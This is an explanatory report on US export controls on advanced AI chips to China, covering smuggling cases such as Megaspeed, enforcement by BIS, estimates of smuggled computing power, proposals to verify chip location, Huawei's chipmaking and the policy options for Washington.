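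Some attempts fail much earlier. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a second American case from March 2026, in which three people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment through Thailand. Nvidia told CRN that the buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it, according to *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. The buyers were outsiders, unlike the Super Micro defendants, who allegedly had help from the people making the sale.

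### What BIS can do about it

A BIS investigation often starts with an exporter's sales records, which the exporter must keep for five years and hand over if BIS asks. BIS can also send officers abroad for an "end-use check" to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. It needs the host government's cooperation, which makes surprise visits difficult. If BIS considers a buyer too risky, it can put the buyer on the Entity List without proving that anyone broke the law.

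BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale, and it does not have to show that the company meant to break the rules. In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, for sending machines through South Korea to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. To send anyone to prison, BIS has to refer the case to the Justice Department, which must prove that the person broke the law wilfully.

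Congress gave BIS $235 million for licensing and enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before. The servers that Company-1 bought cost more than ten times the 2026 budget. In 2025 BIS had fewer than 200 criminal investigators and about a dozen export control officers abroad to cover every type of controlled product. One officer covered South-East Asia and Australia in 2024, when the alleged Super Micro scheme began.

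### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company founded in 2023, became one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia within two years. Bloomberg found that by November 2025 it had imported $4.6 billion of hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. But Nvidia counted only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, according to the Bloomberg figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, or been in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not counted. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that researches illicit trade, found that Megaspeed had a network of owners who may have ties to China.

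Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave this account in a joint statement on 16 November 2026.

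Bloomberg traced $787 million worth of Nvidia chips that Megaspeed imported after the cut-off, as Stanciuc reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Nvidia can refuse to sell to a customer, but server makers and dealers that already hold its chips may still sell to that customer. An Entity List entry for Megaspeed would have bound those sellers too, but BIS did not make one for another 17 months.

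The reason for the delay is in dispute. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce's inquiry had stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (YAC News, 2026) reports that after the lawyer called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, investigators had to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler. Commerce has not said who gave that order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of acting too late.

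Commerce and Justice issued their joint statement to correct what they called "inaccurate information" in the press. They described the transfer to Justice as the next step after the June inspection, but did not mention the lawyer's call. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) adds that Justice had asked for the case.

Both accounts could be true. Agencies routinely pass a case to prosecutors once it looks criminal, and prosecutors may not want a public listing to warn a suspect. But Megaspeed already knew from the June 2025 inspection that it was under investigation, so secrecy is a weak explanation for the whole delay. It also doesn't explain why investigators needed the head of BIS to approve their contact with Nvidia.

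On 23 November 2026, BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They now need a licence for anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said it complies with US and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

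Because the listing came late, it changed less than it would have in 2025. Since 19 November, the remote-access rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any of the three countries, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Because BIS has suspended the affiliates rule, the listing also does not cover any Megaspeed subsidiary that BIS did not name.

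BIS published its decision hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. He had resigned less than two weeks earlier over his ties to Megaspeed's former head. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with export controls. It was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

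Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked why the government had let Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang put national security at risk (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Investigations in Singapore and the United States continue (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). By early December, American prosecutors had not publicly charged Megaspeed or anyone who ran it.

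### What the official figures leave out

In their joint statement, Commerce and Justice defended their record by saying that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, involving "billions of dollars' worth" of chips. The departments did not say how many of the charges had led to convictions or how many defendants were, like Chang, out of reach. Most of that value comes from the Super Micro case. The statement also credits Lutnick's department with the Megaspeed investigation, which began before he took office.

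The second figure was an "eighteen-fold increase" in export control penalties compared with the Biden administration. The departments gave no totals, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the public record. In 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei. Eighteen times that penalty alone is $5.4 billion, more than twenty times the Applied Materials settlement. The claim could be true of a narrower comparison, such as one with a single quiet year, but not of total penalties unless BIS has collected billions that it has not announced.

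Neither figure measures how much smuggling BIS prevents. Prosecutions could rise because BIS is catching a larger share of smugglers or because there is more smuggling.

### How many chips reach China

Public records prove only a small amount of smuggling. C4ADS found in Chinese procurement records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS considers these figures almost certainly too low, since it counted only chips named in the documents.

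Larger estimates depend on models. In June 2025, CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

In April 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a newer estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimated number of individual chips is lower, about 466,000, because many were Blackwell chips, each of which counts as more than one H100. For 2024 alone, Epoch estimated 169,000 chips, fairly close to the CNAS figure.

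Epoch AI reached its total in two ways and combined the results:

- **Chips leaving the legal supply chain.** It added up the alleged cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it for smuggling that nobody had detected. The result was about 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** It multiplied the number of dealers, which it put at between 38 and 150 for 2024, by the number of chips each might sell, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use a dealer. The result was about 700,000.

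The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect, which Epoch AI put at anywhere from 10% to 80%. If 240,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents actually reached China, the true total would be 300,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2.4 million at a 10% rate.

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 90% of the H100-equivalents on the list of cases. Hao Global's 1,776 H100s, which did reach China according to a plea agreement, account for less than 1%. Prosecutors have a guilty plea from one defendant in the Super Micro case and have charged nobody in the Megaspeed case. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

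A third estimate, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, came to about 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The three results are reasonably close but not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI based its model of Chinese dealers on CNAS's. It is fairly safe to conclude that smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, but it is unclear whether the total is nearer to 300,000 or a million.

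### Checking where a chip is

The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would not have fooled an inspector who could ask the chips themselves for proof of their location. One way to get this proof is to time a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

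- Maximum distance = 300 km x round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer, and more in practice because light is slower in optical fibre. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but to make it seem closer, they would have to extract its secret key and put the key in a machine near the server. Relaying the message through a computer in Singapore wouldn't help, because the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

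Estimating a chip's location from network response times works less well near China's borders. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, and ordinary network delays could hide which side of the border a chip is on. BIS or the chipmaker would need trusted servers close by.

The Chip Security Act, one of the measures Congress may attach to the defence bill, would require some form of location verification on advanced chips before export. The version that Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced in May 2025 would give Commerce 180 days to impose this requirement. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. Commerce and the Defense Department would also study further security features.

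Nvidia has objected that built-in controls would give hackers a way into its chips and make foreign customers distrust American technology. Supporters reply that a location check doesn't need access to a customer's data or the ability to switch off a chip. That is true of the timing method, but Nvidia has some reason to worry about what the later study might recommend. Foreign distrust is also a real problem. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, they cited American proposals for tracking chips.

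In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location, partly from signal delays. This makes it harder to argue that location verification is impractical. But a smuggler would not install an optional program, which is the main argument for making the check compulsory.

A smuggler could also keep the chips off the internet, since a company can train a model on a closed network. Supporters answer that a lack of replies is a warning sign, because BIS knows where to look if a customer buys 2,000 servers and none of them ever replies. But chips also fail to reply because of repairs, power cuts or strict security rules, and BIS would have to send someone to find out why. With about a dozen officers abroad, it could not follow up many such warnings.

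## What the evidence says about whether the controls work

In 2022 BIS justified the controls by citing China's weapons and surveillance, but outsiders have no good way to measure the controls' effect on either. They can measure how much computing power Chinese developers have, how good their models are, how many AI chips China can make for itself, and what American and allied companies have lost. China is far behind on computing power but not very far behind on models, so people who accept the same figures still disagree about the policy.

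### How much computing power China has

Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5 and an H20 as 0.15. Like TPP, the measure ignores memory, so it undervalues the H20.

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google owned about a quarter of them and all Chinese companies together just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the products of Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated those too and put China's total at 2.8 million, or about 14% of the world's supply.

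| How Chinese companies got the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally before BIS restricted them | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The legal purchases are in effect a stockpile, which includes about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s that Nvidia sold during the year when slower links were enough to exempt a chip from the rule. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises BIS for overrating link speed in 2022 and underrating what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. H20 sales support the second criticism, since Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of these chips, which make up nearly half of the stockpile even when each is weighted at 0.15.

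Licensed chips have mattered little so far. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government allowed the sales. ChinaTalk did not count the chips.

The estimate for rented chips is the least reliable. ChinaTalk simulated it from reports about individual data centres, such as one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Malaysia, and added an allowance for unreported ones. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from how much computing Chinese AI companies seem to need and also got about 2.8 million, though he warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on rented chips, because of network delays. That doubt seems overstated, since the heavy traffic in a training run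 stays inside the data centre.

Smuggling changes China's share a good deal. Epoch AI's 5% is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. To this one can add the low, middle and high estimates of smuggling that Epoch AI made separately. The world total already includes the smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them to someone, so only China's part of the sum changes:

- No smuggling: 1.1 million / 20 million = 5.5%
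- Low estimate: (1.1 + 0.29) / 20 = 7%
- Middle estimate: (1.1 + 0.66) / 20 = 9%
- High estimate: (1.1 + 1.6) / 20 = 13.5%

Newer evidence supports the upper half of that range. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the server and cooling, that is equivalent to about a million H100s. Part of their evidence is that China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. The same customs category includes ordinary servers, so the trade figures cannot be used to count AI chips.

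Even by the high estimate, all of China would have little more than half the computing power Google owns. Epoch AI puts OpenAI alone at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly the middle estimate for all the chips inside China.

The controls have almost certainly left Chinese developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have had. Smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if they could get enough chips legally. Nobody can say with confidence how large the loss is. Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and the other restricted destinations had recently provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue, but China's share would probably have fallen even without the controls, because American companies have since increased their spending so much.

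### How far Chinese models are behind

In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on an index of ten tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* adds that the model produced 150 million tokens (pieces of text) in the tests, compared with a median of 87 million. Producing more tokens takes more computing power, which is a disadvantage for a company that is short of chips.

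Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, took to match the best closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

These figures may understate how far behind the open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the questions. All of these comparisons also leave out models that American companies have built but not released.

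Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower knowledge to less computing power for training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Some of these statements may be excuses or pleas for subsidies, but companies that compete for customers don't usually gain by publicizing a weakness.

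One reason the gap is so small is that following takes fewer resources than leading. Chinese developers can read published research and train on the answers of American models, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have accused them of doing. They have also had good chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for the R1 model that made it famous, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had been allowed to sell. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are right, Kimi's score is better evidence of weak enforcement than of what a developer can do without the chips.

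Test scores also don't show how many people a company can serve with a model or how many experiments it can run to develop the next one, both of which depend on computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* therefore judges the controls by the gap in total computing power rather than by any single model. This is reasonable up to a point, but this measure would rarely show that the policy had failed, because a government that restricts chips will nearly always find that the targeted country has fewer of them.

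A large gap would not prove that the controls had worked, either. American companies were ahead before October 2022, and they have far more money. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that the long-term contest will depend more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for the next round of investment. If Chinese models fell a year behind, a lack of customers could be as much the cause as a lack of chips.

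### Whether China's chipmakers are catching up

In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading foundry. The October 2022 rule was meant to stop SMIC at 14/16 nanometres, a much less advanced level. SMIC could not buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that other foundries use for the smallest circuits, so it used older deep-ultraviolet machines and exposed each layer several times (multi-patterning). Many people took the phone as proof that the controls had failed.

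An AI chip is much harder to make this way because it is much larger. Rhodium Group's *All In* gives the example of a silicon wafer with 20 random defects. If the wafer holds 600 phone processors, 580 of them work, a yield of 97%. If it holds 66 chips the size of an A100, only 46 work, a yield of 70%. Multi-patterning adds steps, and each step can introduce more defects. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its AI chips was close to 40%, double that of a year earlier.

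Huawei has since redesigned its chips around SMIC's limits. Each Ascend 910C, its 2025 chip, had two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each. Many of the pieces used in 910Cs reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each. Its 8-bit speed is about half that of the H100, a chip from 2022.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's output at 1–2% of American output.

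The main limit on Huawei's output is now high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the ban of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out this year. Its breakdown of the 1.5 million chips shows how dependent Huawei still is:

- 750,000 use slower memory that is not HBM;
- 430,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM in the older 910C design;
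- 240,000 use HBM made in China;
- 80,000 use smuggled HBM in the newer 950 design.

If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. This projection relies on Huawei's own roadmap and on outside estimates of how fast the Chinese memory maker CXMT can expand, so it could be well off. But even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

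Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which matters for running models, than on speed. Measured by bandwidth, its output in 2028 rises to about 3% of Nvidia's, and its newer 950 chip may match Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar. Software is a bigger handicap. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they still could not complete a training run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

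Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a home market without Nvidia, which it could not have won by itself. Chinese AI companies used to have little reason to put up with Huawei's software, but now they have to, and each bug they report makes the next version better. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest. By the end of 2025, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China.

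The usual reply is that Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, set targets for domestic production. Beijing has also helped to create the protected market for Chinese chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another Nvidia chip designed for China, according to the Institute for Progress. Gaining customers also does not give SMIC access to extreme-ultraviolet machines. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 nanometres or above until at least 2030, with about half of TSMC's transistor density.

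The controls have probably made Chinese companies try harder to replace Nvidia, but for now the limits on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) keep them from making enough chips to do it. Those limits therefore look more effective than the limits on finished chips, which smugglers can carry.

### What American and allied companies have lost

Nvidia's annual reports show that its revenue from China grew but became a smaller share of the total. China, including Hong Kong, provided about $7.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, or 26% of revenue. Three years later it provided $17.1 billion, or 13%. The H20 restriction of April 2025 did more damage. Besides the inventory charge, Nvidia reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

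Nvidia loses less overall than its lost sales in China suggest. When TSMC's capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are scarce, not making a chip for Alibaba can free up supplies for one that Microsoft will buy. Jensen Huang worries more about later, when supply catches up and a generation of Chinese programmers has learned Huawei's software.

Smaller suppliers have less room to adjust. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers' shares did worse than the market, losing about $130 billion in total value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell. They also dropped Chinese customers that the government had not targeted, and the study found no sign that they moved supply chains home or to friendly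 countries. But the study covers many technologies besides AI chips, and share prices reflect investors' fears as well as actual events.

The controls at first brought extra business to toolmakers in allied countries, as Chinese factories rushed to buy machines before the next rule. ASML made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China. That share has since fallen, and the MATCH Act could lower it further. American Action Forum points out that foreign companies under weaker controls can take the sales that American companies give up.

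China has also retaliated. By late 2023 it had restricted some uses of memory from the American company Micron and limited exports of gallium, germanium and graphite, which chip and battery makers need. In 2025 it cut off rare earths and magnets, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to get them back, SemiAnalysis reported. The cutoff hurt carmakers and many others with no stake in AI chips. The remote-access rule has also hurt data-centre operators with Chinese tenants. They are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have put related loans on hold, according to Nanos and colleagues.

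### Tighten, sell or give up

Anthropic and many China hawks in Washington want tighter controls. David Feith of the Hudson Institute makes this case, as does Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, who opposed the H200 sales in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. They argue that computing power is America's clearest advantage and that Huawei cannot fill the gap soon. Some add that AI may shortly be able to build its own successors, so that a lead of even a few months could become decisive. Anthropic also wants to be able to slow its own work for safety, which it thinks the United States can afford only if China slows too. (It competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back.)

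Huang and David Sacks, the former White House adviser, would rather sell China less advanced chips and keep its developers dependent on American technology. The administration gave the same reasoning for allowing H200 sales. Beijing has so far kept those sales small, and the strategy also works only if they lead Chinese buyers to order fewer chips from Huawei. Another option is to rent China access to chips through American cloud companies, which can cut off a customer later, whereas chips can't be recalled once they are sold.

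Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, modelled the choice. It compared the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent:

| | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent from American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
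| Strict enforcement, no H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

At any given level of Chinese chipmaking, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger computing lead. But if Huang is right that access to American chips keeps Chinese chipmaking weak while strict controls make it strong, the lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and looser controls also earn Nvidia the revenue. If memory and chipmaking machines set the pace of Chinese chipmaking, as Epoch AI's work suggests, strict controls could produce a 17-fold lead. A rapid rise in CXMT's output of HBM would therefore most weaken the case for tighter controls. Supporters would also have to explain why Chinese models were still only three months behind if the computing gap had doubled.

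Few people in Washington openly call for dropping most of the controls. The Chinese government does. Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo, two American writers on technology and China, came close in January 2025, when they argued in *MIT Technology Review* for cooperating on AI instead of racing. Asia Society describes the broader complaint that wide restrictions may speed up Chinese self-reliance and weaken American companies without a security gain that anyone has defined or measured. The criticism about measurement is fair, since BIS has never published a target for judging the policy. The claim about self-reliance is easier to test. It would look weak if Huawei were still making about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028, and strong if Chinese developers chose Huawei's chips when they could freely buy Nvidia's.
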